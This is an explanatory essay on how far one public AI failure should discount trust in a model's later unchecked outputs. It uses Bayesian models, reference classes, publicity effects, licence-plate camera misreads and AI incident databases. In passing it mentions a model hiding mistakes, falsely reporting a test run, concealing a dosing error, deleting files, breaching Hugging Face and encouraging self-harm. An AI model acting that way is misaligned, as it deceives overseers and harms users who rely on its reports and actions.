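# How much one public failure should discount an AI model's later correct outputs

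## What is being asked

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of data to produce text, code, predictions or actions. Every model makes errors, but only a few become widely known. A *public failure* is an error or act of misbehaviour by a model that did become widely known. People who keep using the model afterwards must decide how far to trust it. The *discount* is how much they should lower their probability that an unchecked output is correct, or that an unobserved action is acceptable. If a careful user would have given an answer a 99% chance of being correct before the failure and should now give it 96%, the discount is three percentage points.

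An output that the reader knows to be correct needs no discount, so it is puzzling to ask how large the discount should be for later outputs that are in fact correct. For example, in October 2025 an OpenAI executive wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a different, later model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. This time the company had privately asked outside mathematicians to verify the proof, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, and the proof was right. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, set out a simplified version that they had verified themselves. A reader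 who can follow their argument has no reason to discount it because of the October error.

Most readers cannot follow the reasoning behind the May claim. Someone who saw only the headline had some reason to hesitate, because the company had made a false claim of the same sort seven months earlier. The question therefore concerns correct outputs that the reader cannot yet see are correct. When the reader has to decide, such an output looks just like a plausible wrong one, so whatever doubt is right for an unchecked output applies to both. Avoiding bad answers this way means rejecting some good ones too.

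AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) reports a US poll from July and August 2026 in which only 9% of adults were extremely or very confident that information from AI is reliable, and 49% had little or no confidence in it. In the same poll, 20% said such information is easy to verify.

### Three kinds of public failure

People use the word "failure" for at least three different events, and each is evidence about something different.

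The simplest kind of public failure is a wrong answer, such as an incorrect sum, a misdated treaty or a citation of a court case that does not exist. Such an error is evidence about the model's *reliability*, the share of its outputs on a stated kind of task that are correct or acceptable. The kind of task has to be stated because a wrong sum is better evidence about the next sum than about the next translation.

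The other kind of failure is harmful or dishonest conduct, such as deleting a user's files or hiding a mistake, which a model may carry out with great competence. Pandey (2026), in *AI's four colliding crises*, identifies OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as the start of a wave of such revelations in the summer and autumn of 2026. A successful break-in raises doubt about what a model will do when nobody is watching, rather than about its arithmetic. This is why the definition of the discount covers unobserved actions as well as unchecked outputs. The two kinds of failure can overlap. A model that falsely reports having run a test has given an answer that is both wrong and dishonest.

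A developer's false claims about its model also count here, because people hold them against the model even though the failure is someone else's. In October 2025, for example, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", as quoted in eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. The Decoder explained that "open" on the website means only that Bloom does not know of a solution. Most of the posts soon disappeared, and the researchers admitted the mistake.

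On Bloom's account, the model had done a useful literature search and people at the company had misdescribed it. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, called the episode a blunder by the company's leading scientists, but also wrote that the model had scraped answers from the internet and passed them off as its own. The discount depends on who is right. If Bloom is right, the episode should lower confidence in OpenAI's next announcement a good deal, and in GPT-5's next answer very little. Distrust of the people who make these announcements is common anyway. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of Americans said they have not so much trust, or none at all, in the leaders of AI companies.

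### Belief and reliance

The discount is a change in *belief*, meaning the probability a person gives to an output being correct. *Reliance* means acting on the output. Researchers who study how people work with computers similarly distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, and they have found that the two can diverge. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it highly. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes students who complained of AI's invented facts and shallow reasoning, including one who called it "terrible at math", but who still used it because at two in the morning there was nobody else to ask.

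What a person should do with an answer depends on the stakes and the alternatives as well as on the probability of error. A pharmacist may be 99.9% sure of a dose and still look it up. Suppose that checking an answer takes one minute and always exposes an error, while an undetected error wastes an hour. Checking then saves time on average when the chance of error is above 1 in 60, or about 1.7%. A failure that raises the chance of error from 0.5% to 1% doubles it but gives the user no reason to start checking, whereas a rise from 1% to 2% does. How much to discount the model's outputs is therefore a separate question from whether the user should behave differently.

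Philosophers often use "trust" in a more demanding sense. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) reports Nickel and Vaesen's 2012 distinction between relying on someone, which means predicting that they will behave in a certain way, and trusting them, which means judging that they ought to. It also cites Russell Hardin, a theorist of trust, for whom trust requires believing that the other party takes my interests to heart. That requirement seems to rule out trusting AI systems in this sense. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) discusses "mere reliance", in which a person acts only on the probability that a technology will work. The discount concerns prediction. A user may feel let down by a model, perhaps with reason, but that feeling does not show how likely the next answer is to be wrong. Something like a motive still matters where it helps prediction, since a model that hid one error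 may well hide another.

### Two things a failure can change

A failure can change two estimates that are easy to confuse: the chance that the next output is wrong, and the chance that the model has a fault that will keep producing errors until someone repairs or replaces the model.

The chance that a model's next output is wrong and the chance that it has a lasting fault can change independently. If a search tool that an assistant depends on breaks for an afternoon, the assistant's next answer is quite likely to be wrong, even though the model has no lasting fault. If a model turns out to have a permanent weakness that shows only on dates before 1600, the chance of a lasting fault is 100%, but its next answer, to a question about cooking, is about as reliable as before. Someone with a single answer in hand cares mostly about the next output. A hospital choosing an assistant for the coming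 year also has to care about lasting faults, because the same fault can affect thousands of patients.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It uses two inputs. The *prior probability* is the probability one gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another.

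The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), a racehorse whose odds of winning are 7 to 5 has a 7/12 chance of winning. The rule then takes one line:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

In a medical example, one person in 100 has a certain illness. A test for it comes out positive for 90% of people who have it and 9% of people who do not. A positive result is therefore ten times as probable if the person is ill, which means the likelihood ratio is 10. The odds of illness are 1 to 99 before the test and 10 to 99 after a positive result, which is a probability of 10/109, or about 9%. Counting people gives the same answer. Among 10,000 people, 90 of the 100 who are ill test positive, as do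 891 of the 9,900 who are healthy, so 90 of the 981 people who test positive are ill, or about 9%.

The result has multiplied the odds of illness by ten, but the person is still probably healthy. People who look only at the test and forget how rare the illness is commit what psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. For AI models, the *base rate* is how often failures occur among all comparable uses, before considering the case at hand, and it is often hard to find out. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, reports the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that people announce AI successes in mathematics and keep quiet about the failed attempts. The paper calls the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". Similarly, people who read news of a failure hear of one bad output and seldom learn how many uses went well.

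Bayes' rule also explains some disagreements. Two people who agree on the likelihood ratio, which measures how strong the evidence is, will still reach different probabilities if they start from different priors. So after the same public failure, two careful users may discount a model's later outputs by different amounts without either reasoning incorrectly. To settle their disagreement, they would have to argue about what they believed before the failure, and why.

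### A hypothetical assistant

In this example, an assistant answers one kind of question and is either a *sound model*, which fails once in 1,000 uses, or a *flawed model*, which fails once in 10. A user cannot tell which by looking at it. Before any failure, the user gives a 5% probability (odds of 1 to 19) to its being flawed, perhaps because about one in twenty comparable assistants has turned out that way. For simplicity, each use succeeds or fails independently of the others, and the assistant never changes type. The numbers are invented, and real assistants do not come in only two grades.

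These figures fix the starting point. The chance that the next answer is wrong is

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00595,

or about 6 in 1,000. The user should therefore begin by giving an unchecked answer a 99.4% chance of being correct. About five-sixths of the remaining risk comes from the 5% possibility that the assistant is flawed, so news that bears on that possibility matters a good deal more than its small size would suggest.

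The figures also limit the discount. Even a flawed model gets nine answers in ten right, so no failure should push the user's confidence in an answer of this kind below 90%. If the chance of a lasting fault rose from 5% almost to certainty, the chance that the next answer is correct would fall by less than ten percentage points. How much a single failure raises the chance of a lasting fault depends on the likelihood ratio.

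### Two simple answers

One common reaction to a public failure is "never trust it again". This reaction is partly justified. Flawed models fail more often than sound ones, so a failure is evidence that the model is flawed. The rule is also reasonable when a repeat would be disastrous and a good substitute is available. A clinic that catches its assistant concealing a dosing error does not need to know the exact probability of a repeat before switching to another assistant.

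Rejecting a model after one public failure works poorly as a general policy. A sound model with a million uses a day fails about a thousand times a day, so this rule would eventually retire every popular model, and the replacements would fail sometimes too. It is also unclear whether the rule covers one model or all of a company's models. The unit distance proof did not come from GPT-5, so a reader who stopped trusting "OpenAI's AI" in October 2025 would have distrusted the model behind the proof because of how OpenAI had described a different one.

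The opposite reaction is to judge each output on its merits. This is right about truth, since a proof is valid or invalid whoever produced it. Bloom followed this rule well. After rebuking OpenAI in October, Bloom joined the mathematicians who examined the later result in May, and wrote that the AI's original proof was "completely valid". When a check is easy and conclusive, nobody needs to consider the model's past.

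But the rule assumes that the reader can judge an output's merits. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) observes that people who ask a model about their health usually know too little medicine to verify the reply. Their real decision may be whether to ask a model at all. At that point they have no output to judge, so they have to rely on what they know about the model, including its failures.

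## How far one failure should move an estimate of reliability

Suppose someone checks a randomly chosen output from an AI assistant and finds it wrong. Failures that reach the news are not random picks, which affects how much they can show, but the arithmetic is easiest to follow with a random pick. There are two common ways to calculate how far the failure should lower the estimate of the assistant's reliability. The *rate model* treats reliability as an unknown number anywhere between 0% and 100%, while the *two-type model* treats the assistant as either sound or flawed. They can produce very different discounts for the same failure.

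### Reliability as an unknown rate

A user who thinks that an assistant gets about 99% of answers right is rarely certain of the figure. It might be 98% or 99.5%. Statisticians often write down such a belief as a *beta distribution*, which has two settings, a and b. They work like an imaginary record of a successes and b failures. If p is the assistant's reliability, the belief gives each possible value of p a weight proportional to

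p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1)

and the expected reliability, which is also the probability that the next answer is correct, is a/(a + b). The sum a + b is the weight of the prior. A user with a = 99 and b = 1 expects 99% reliability, and so does a user with a = 990 and b = 10, but the larger numbers stand for ten times as much evidence.

Now a checked answer turns out to be wrong. If the reliability is p, the probability of a failure is 1 − p, so Bayes' rule multiplies the belief by (1 − p). This raises the exponent of (1 − p) by one and changes nothing else. The result is another beta distribution, with a successes and b + 1 failures, and expected reliability moves

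from a/(a + b) to a/(a + b + 1).

The new figure is the old one multiplied by (a + b)/(a + b + 1), which is a proportional fall of 1/(a + b + 1). A correct answer would instead have added one to a. This is the *beta-binomial model*: a beta prior combined with counts of successes and failures. For three users who all begin at 99%, it gives these results:

| Weight of the prior (a + b) | Expected reliability after one failure | Discount in percentage points | Chance of error, starting from 1% |
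|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.0% | 9.0 | 10.0% |
| 100 | 98.0% | 0.98 | 1.98% |
| 1,000 | 98.9% | 0.10 | 1.10% |

All three users began with the same estimate and saw the same failure, but one user's estimated chance of error rose tenfold, while another's rose by a tenth. How much a single failure should count therefore depends on how much evidence lay behind the earlier estimate.

A user with no evidence still has to choose a and b. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every rate as equally probable, which means setting a = 1 and b = 1. On that assumption, an event that has happened in all n trials has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of happening again, a result known as the *rule of succession*. *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902) applies the rule to the sunrise. Taking recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, Laplace put the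 odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to one. If the record includes failures, the same prior gives (successes + 1)/(trials + 2). An assistant with 98 correct answers out of 98 therefore has an estimated reliability of 99/100, and one failure lowers it to 99/101, as in the middle row of the table.

The rule works badly when there is no earlier record. Someone who had never heard of the assistant would start by estimating its reliability at 1/2 and, after one failure, lower that to 1/3. Nobody should conclude from a single bad answer that a commercial assistant gets two-thirds of its answers wrong. Laplace noticed this weakness too, and added that the odds of a sunrise are far higher for a person who understands what regulates the days and seasons. For AI models, the equivalent knowledge is how comparable models have done. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) sets out a Bayesian method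 for evaluating language models that lets evaluators include earlier evidence in the prior where they can justify it.

### How many successes make up for one failure

Suppose that s correct answers follow the failure. Expected reliability is then (a + s)/(a + b + 1 + s). Setting this equal to the old estimate, a/(a + b), and solving for s gives

s = a/b.

After one failure, a source that the user thought was 99% reliable needs 99 successes to bring the estimate back to 99%. A source starting at 99.9% needs 999, and one starting at 50% needs one. This number doesn't depend on the weight of the prior, so all three users in the table need to see the same 99 successes, even though their discounts differ by a factor of about 90.

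A failure moves the estimate further than a success does when the user already expects success. If the user starts out expecting 99 correct answers in 100, one failure at that point lowers the estimate 99 times as far as one success would raise it. But the user also expects 99 successes for every failure, so the expected rises and falls balance out. Trust that falls fast and returns slowly can therefore be rational, although only experiments can show whether people's trust moves at the right speed.

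Early successes also raise the estimate more than later ones. With a prior weight of 10, the first nine correct answers recover half of the loss, and the other half takes 90 more. With a weight of 100, recovering half of the loss takes about 33 correct answers. A user whose estimate returns to 99% also has more evidence behind it than before the failure. The user who started with a = 99 and b = 1 now has the equivalent of 198 successes and 2 failures, so another failure would lower the estimate by about half a percentage point instead of a full one.

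The a/b rule restores the *expected* reliability, but safety engineers often want confidence that the failure rate is below a limit. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) considers software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The requirement was 99% confidence that the software would fail on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. Under Laplace's prior, meeting it takes 4,602 demands without a failure. If the software fails once, the total rises to 6,635 demands, and if it fails twice, to 8,402.

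The software needs 5,635 more successes if it fails on the 1,000th demand, but only 2,033 more if it fails on the 4,602nd, the last of the original test. In the second case, the a/b rule would require 4,602 successes to restore the expected reliability the software had just before the failure. The engineers need fewer because a longer record narrows the range of plausible failure rates, even if the average stays a little worse.

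Littlewood and Wright argued against the rule that, after a failure, testers should fix the fault, treat the software as new and repeat the same test. They pointed out that software given the same test often enough will eventually pass, whatever its true failure rate. An early failure can also indicate poor workmanship or an overly complex design, and treating the software as new discards that information.

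### Reliability as a hidden type

In the running example, the odds that the assistant is flawed start at 1 to 19. A flawed model fails once in 10 uses and a sound one once in 1,000, so the likelihood ratio for a failure is 100:

odds of "flawed" after the failure = 1/19 × 100 = 100/19

The probability that the assistant is flawed is now 100/119, or about 84%. The chance that the next answer is wrong is

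0.16 × 0.001 + 0.84 × 0.1 = 0.084.

One failure has lowered expected reliability from 99.4% to 91.6%, a drop of nearly eight percentage points. In the rate model, the estimate of a user who started at 99.4% with a prior weight of 100 would have fallen by about one point.

The size of this fall depends heavily on the invented figures. If only 1% of comparable assistants were flawed, one failure would lower expected reliability from 99.8% to 94.9%. If only 0.1% were flawed, it would fall from 99.9% to 99.0%. How often flawed models fail also matters. If they failed once in 100 uses instead of once in 10, the likelihood ratio would be 10, the probability of a flaw would rise from 5% to 34%, and expected reliability would fall from about 99.9% to 99.6%.

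Trust falls further in this example than in most versions of the rate model, but it also recovers sooner. A sound model answers correctly with probability 0.999 and a flawed one with probability 0.9, so each success multiplies the odds of a flaw by about 0.9. After 45 successes in a row, those odds are lower than they were before the failure, because a flawed model has less than a 1% chance of getting through 45 uses without failing again. Under the a/b rule, with the same starting reliability, recovery would take 167 successes.

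Successes before the failure count the same way. If the user had already checked 100 answers and found them all correct, the failure would raise the probability of a flaw only to about 0.015%. The 84% figure applies to an assistant that the user has hardly tested.

Laplace used a two-type calculation too, in the same chapter as the sunrise. An urn contains two balls, either both white or one white and one black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again, and both draws are white. If the two possibilities were equally probable at the start, the probability that both balls are white is now 4/5, and the probability of another white draw is 9/10. Laplace stopped there, but if the next ball were black, the urn could not hold two white balls, so the probability of white would fall to 1/2 and stay there however many white draws followed. Under the rule of succession, the black draw would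 lower the probability only from 3/4 to 3/5, and later white draws would raise it again.

### Why the two models disagree

In the rate model a failure adjusts a number, and in the two-type model it helps to reveal what kind of assistant the user has. Both follow from one formula. Let q be the assistant's failure rate, about which the user is unsure. Before any failure, the chance that the next use fails is the average of q. After one failure, it is the average of q² divided by the average of q. Subtracting one from the other gives

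rise in the chance of failure = variance of q ÷ average of q.

This holds for any prior. The variance measures the spread of plausible failure rates. A user who is almost sure of the rate learns almost nothing from one failure, whereas a small chance that the assistant is very bad adds a lot of variance while hardly changing the average. In the running example, dividing the variance of about 0.00047 by the average of 0.00595 gives the rise of nearly eight percentage points in the estimated failure rate. A beta prior with the same average would produce the same rise if its weight were about 12.

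The two models differ less than they seem to. A beta prior with an average of 99% and a weight of 10 has b = 0.1, so it puts most of its probability very close to perfect reliability and spreads the rest over much lower values, which is similar to a belief in two types.

Philosophers who study testimony have built the same two models for human sources, and *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares them. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann assume that a source is either perfectly reliable or answers at random. One report known to be false therefore shows that the source answers at random, and later correct reports can't change that conclusion. Erik Olsson instead spreads belief over every degree of reliability, from perfect accuracy to consistent lying. A known error then multiplies the belief in each reliability x by 1 − x, as in the beta-binomial calculation.

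Both philosophical models also cover the harder case in which the listener is unsure whether a report is true and has to judge the source partly by how plausible the report seemed beforehand. As a result, someone who believes that vaccines cause autism will trust an assistant less for correctly denying it. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model solves this problem. The calculations above assume that the user knows the failure was real.

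When the consequences of an error are severe, an assessor may not want to trust any single prior. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) have the assessor give only the probability that the failure rate lies in each of several ranges. They then find which prior consistent with those probabilities gives the software the lowest chance of running without failure in future. This worst-case prior puts all its probability on a few exact failure rates, much like the sound and flawed types, and they stress that it does not describe what the assessor believes. A two-type calculation can therefore be a reasonable precaution for a reactor even if nobody thinks there are only two types of software, though it would probably be too cautious for an assistant that suggests recipes.

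A user can also combine the two models by adding several beta distributions together. One broad distribution gives the rate model, and two narrow ones approximate the two-type model. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) fitted such mixtures to AI systems' results and used a statistical criterion to choose the number of components, between one and four. On a set of 3,600 graduate-level questions, with five attempts at each, one component was enough every time. This mildly supports smooth variation over sharp types. However, it concerns how one system's success rate varies across questions, and assistants could still fall into more distinct groups.

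### Exchangeable trials

Both models assume that the trials are *exchangeable*, meaning that the order of successes and failures doesn't affect their probability. Littlewood and Wright therefore reach the same conclusion from one failure in 6,635 demands whenever it occurs. They thought the related assumption of independence reasonable for a reactor, where demands are far apart in time. It is less safe for an assistant, which may misread a spreadsheet at the start of a conversation and then get the next ten answers wrong for the same reason. Those ten wrong answers should count as one failure.

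Laplace noted that if a coin keeps landing heads, we suspect it is biased towards heads, but if someone changes the coin before each throw, the earlier throws are no evidence about the next one. Replacing the model behind a product is something like changing the coin, except that the new model may share some of the old one's faults.

Salako and Muhammad cite work by Salako and Zhao in which slight correlations between software runs had a large effect on conservative assessments. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a few failures undermine confidence in the software if they fall in a pattern that the assessor did not expect. This happens when the failures are isolated but the assessor was sure that outcomes tend to repeat, or when they are clustered but the assessor was sure that outcomes tend to alternate.

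Repeated tests of the same task cause a similar problem, because they make a record look longer than it is. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks. The average success rate was 48%. Treating the 400 attempts as independent gave a standard error (the likely error in that average) of 2.5 percentage points, while accounting for there being only 20 tasks gave 7.3 points. By this measure, the 400 attempts were worth fewer than 50 independent ones. So a user who has run 20 favourite prompts 20 times each should not give their prior a weight of 400. In this example, the proportional discount after a failure on a new task would be about 2% instead of 0.25%.

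### The choice of reference class

Every failure belongs to many groups of uses, called *reference classes*. If an assistant invents a citation of a Victorian court case, the failure can be counted among all its answers, its legal answers or its answers about nineteenth-century law. The choice of class can greatly change the discount. The table takes a hypothetical record of checked answers, with *a* successes and *b* failures, and adds one more failure about nineteenth-century law.

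| Reference class | Record before the failure | Reliability before and after | Successes needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 20 failures in 10,000 | 99.80% to 99.79% | 499 |
| Legal questions | 5 failures in 210 | 97.6% to 97.2% | 41 |
| Nineteenth-century law | 1 failure in 10 | 90.0% to 81.8% | 9 |

The discount is a hundredth of a percentage point in the top row and about eight points in the bottom one, and the arithmetic is correct in every row. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* (2007) that any account of probability that can usefully guide belief faces some version of the reference class problem, not only accounts that define probability as a frequency. Hájek's response was to treat conditional probabilities as basic. On this approach, an assistant has one reliability given that the question is legal and another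 given that it concerns the nineteenth century, but no single reliability regardless of the question.

Milletarì and Kundu examined results for an open model, Qwen-3.8-27b, which completed 64% of tasks in a simulated retail business and 46% in a consulting one. They also show how the mix of tasks affects an overall score. If an AI agent succeeds at 20% of one kind of task and 80% of another, and the harder kind makes up three-quarters of the work, its overall success rate is 35%. If the easier kind makes up three-quarters instead, the rate is 65%, although the agent has not changed. An assistant's measured reliability can therefore fall just because people start asking it harder questions.

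Narrowing the class to the exact prompt that failed does not avoid the problem, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A screenshot of one bad answer therefore does not show that the prompt always produces it. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) keeps a separate beta distribution for each prompt. In one comparison of two models on 80 prompts, a single run favoured Model A on 41 of them. Repeated runs showed that Model A had a better than 75% chance of winning on only 23.

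Narrow classes are the most relevant, but they contain little data. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) describes this trade-off for evaluators who report results separately for each kind of task. It recommends small area estimation, a survey research technique that uses results from other groups to steady the estimate for a small one. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) similarly uses a beta-binomial model that covers several tasks at once. In its simulated comparison of two AI models, a simpler method missed a real difference between them, partly because one task had very few questions.

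In the legal example, the assistant got 98% of the 200 other legal questions right. Suppose the user counts this as 20 extra nineteenth-century cases answered at the same rate. The starting estimate for nineteenth-century law is then 95.3% instead of 90%, and the new failure lowers it to 92.3%, a discount of three points, which is between the extremes in the table. The user chose 20 by judging how similar the two kinds of legal question are, and another user could defend 5 or 50.

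More data makes that judgement easier, but it is still needed. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that making many predictions at once eases the problem, because statistical tools can then keep it small across the whole set. Those tools cannot settle which class is right for an individual case. A company that has graded millions of outputs can test whether the model really is less reliable on nineteenth-century law, but a lawyer with one citation to check usually cannot.

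### Which model fits an AI system

The rate model fits best when failures have many small, unrelated causes and the record is long. Wrong dates in answers to general history questions are a good example. The assistant has seen some facts often and others rarely, and its choice of words is partly random. After a few thousand checked answers, one more error barely changes the estimated error rate.

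The two-type model fits better when many failures would share a single hidden cause, such as an assistant's broken calculator or a new model's tendency to hide its mistakes. One failure can then make a cause that seemed unlikely the leading explanation, especially if a sound model would almost never fail in that way. The two-type model also suits new products, which haven't yet had the long run of successes that would make a serious flaw unlikely.

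To choose between them, a user can consider the plausible explanations for the failure. If they all imply about the same failure rate, the rate model is enough. If one implies a rate 100 times as high as the others, the user should keep it as a separate hypothesis and take its prior probability from the base rate among similar systems.

Users are often unsure both whether a model is flawed and how unreliable a flawed model would be. In the running example, beta distributions can represent this uncertainty, with an average of 99.9% and a weight of 1,000 for a sound model's reliability, and an average of 90% and a weight of 10 for a flawed model's. One failure still raises the probability of a flaw to 84%, but it also lowers the expected reliability of a flawed model from 90% to 82%, because the user had little evidence for the original figure. The chance that the next answer is correct falls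 to about 85%, compared with 91.6% when the two failure rates are treated as known.

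## What publicity does to the weight of a failure

The calculations so far assume a randomly chosen output, but users, journalists and researchers see an enormous number of outputs and share the few that are shocking, funny or harmful. Someone who reads about one of these learns only that at least one of the model's many uses went wrong and that somebody published it, not that the model failed on a single try.

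### How the number of uses changes the evidence

Suppose that a good model fails once in a million uses and a bad one once in 10,000. These rates are much lower than those of the sound and flawed models, as suits an error serious enough to make the news. Suppose also that one failure in 1,000 becomes public, whichever model is responsible. The expected number of public failures is then

λ = number of uses × failure rate × share of failures that become public.

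If failures are independent, the number that become public follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. With λ as the expected number of public failures, the probability of none is e^(−λ), and the probability of exactly one is λe^(−λ).

After a million uses, λ is 0.001 for the good model and 0.1 for the bad one. The chance of at least one public failure is about 0.1% for the good model and 9.5% for the bad one, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 95, almost as high as the 100 for a failure found by a random check. After a billion uses, λ is 1 for the good model and 100 for the bad one. The bad model is practically certain to have had a public failure, but the good model has a 63% chance of one too, so the ratio falls to about 1.6.

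A reader who knows there was *exactly* one public failure has much better evidence. The bad model should have produced about 100 public failures after a billion uses, so a single one strongly suggests that the model is the good one.

| Uses | Expected public failures, good and bad model | "At least one" favours | "Exactly one" favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.001 and 0.1 | bad model, 95 to 1 | bad model, 91 to 1 |
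| 10 million | 0.01 and 1 | bad model, 64 to 1 | bad model, 37 to 1 |
| 100 million | 0.1 and 10 | bad model, 11 to 1 | good model, 200 to 1 |
| 1 billion | 1 and 100 | bad model, 1.6 to 1 | good model, about 10^41 to 1 |

For k public failures, the likelihood ratio in favour of the bad model is

(bad failure rate ÷ good failure rate)^k × e^−(λ of bad model − λ of good model).

Each public failure multiplies the odds of the bad model by 100, and each use without a reported failure lowers them slightly. After about 47 million uses, a single failure no longer favours the bad model. After a billion uses, it would take 22 failures to favour it. Readers therefore learn little from a headline that a popular model has failed unless they also know how many such failures there have been, how severe they were and how many uses they came from.

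The figure of 10^41 is unreliable because it assumes that the reader knows what share of failures becomes public. If the share were one in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000, a single public failure after a billion uses would favour the bad model by 37:1. Even a one-in-1,000 chance that the share is that low cuts the odds for the good model from 10^41:1 to about 1,000:1. In practice, doubts about reporting limit how much anyone can learn from a count of public failures.

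The discount is small throughout this example. If the user starts with a 5% probability that the model is bad, the chance that the next use fails is about 6 in a million. Learning of at least one public failure raises that chance to about 84 in a million if the model has had a million uses, and to about 9 in a million if it has had a billion. Both increases are smaller than a hundredth of a percentage point.

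### A share of what?

The same system can look excellent or dreadful depending on which number of uses its errors are divided by. Police in Roseville, California, use Flock Safety cameras, which read the licence plates of passing vehicles with machine learning and send an alert when a plate seems to match one on a list of stolen or wanted vehicles. In a public statement, the Roseville Police Department counted 1,427 alerts about stolen or felony vehicles, of which 1,011 (71%) were misreads and 416 were correct.

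The figure spread in July 2026 under headlines such as *Flock Cameras Got the Wrong License Plate 71% of the Time* (Dellinger, 2026). The 71% is a share of alerts, which the cameras send only for the tiny fraction of plates that seem to match the list. Dellinger explained this in the article, but anyone who read only the headline would think the cameras misread most plates.

Roseville's statement does not give the number of plates read, but figures from another Californian city suggest its scale. The Emeryville Police Department's usage statistics page, *Emeryville CA PD*, lists 399,322 vehicles detected by 16 cameras in 30 days. CBS News reported that Roseville had ten cameras and approval for ten more. If ten Roseville cameras were as busy as Emeryville's, they would have recorded about six million vehicles over the two years covered by the alerts, which would mean one false alert for every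 6,000 vehicles. With 20 cameras, it would be one in 12,000. Wanted vehicles are so rare that even this low error rate produced more than twice as many false alerts as correct ones. The medical test described earlier gave mostly false positives for the same reason.

These estimates do not give the misread rate either, since most misread plates match nothing on the list and go unnoticed. Flock's own accuracy figure is for individual characters rather than whole plates. According to a Business Insider report quoted in Techdirt's *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time* (2026), the company says its cameras correctly read more than 96% of licence plate characters in optimal conditions. If errors were independent and the rate were exactly 96%, the cameras would get all seven characters of a plate right only about 75% of the time. Flock also said that Roseville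 had older hardware and had placed its cameras unusually high and far from the road, and that performance had since improved. The police disputed that it had improved.

A large total can mislead in the other direction. Hughes (2026), in *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras Working*, applied Flock's claimed 99% accuracy to 20 billion scans a month and got 200 million mistakes. The multiplication is right, but few of those mistakes would lead to an alert, let alone a police stop.

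The right denominator depends on the decision. An officer who receives an alert needs the share of alerts that are correct, and on Roseville's figures should give an unchecked alert only a 29% chance of being right. A driver worried about being flagged by mistake needs the share of passing vehicles that are wrongly flagged. Neither figure is much help to a detective searching the stored images. The police stressed that the 71% error rate does not apply to manual searches. It also leaves out wanted vehicles that the cameras failed to record, which was another of the department's complaints, according to Techdirt.

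Incident counts over time raise the same problem. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out that a rising count can mean that people report more incidents, that they use AI more, or that each use has become more harmful. They tried to separate these explanations for conversations in which people in the US sought support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

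Whether the problem grew or shrank depends on the measure. A search of one incident database found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold rise. Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's published figures and estimates of user numbers to calculate that harmful conversations rose by two-thirds, from about 2.4 million to 4 million, while all conversations of this kind rose from about 4 million to 12 million. The harmful share therefore fell by almost half, from 60% to about 33%.

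The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots. OpenAI had also measured its models' replies on deliberately challenging conversations, so the true harmful shares were probably lower. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues gave a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per use had fallen, a 10% probability that both had grown, and the rest to "unclassifiable". Still, two and 12 database entries against millions of estimated cases show how small a share of failures can become public.

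### What incident collections record

People who want more than headlines can consult public collections of AI incidents. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which records harms and near harms involving AI systems and contained almost 1,700 incidents by September 2026. Volunteers submit reports, mostly news articles, and human editors decide what qualifies. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, and that most contributors submitted stories they happened to come across. The OECD runs a larger collection that uses language models to sort clusters of news articles. It held 14,530 incidents and hazards when Mengesha and colleagues examined it, but it can list one event twice if articles about it appear more than four days apart.

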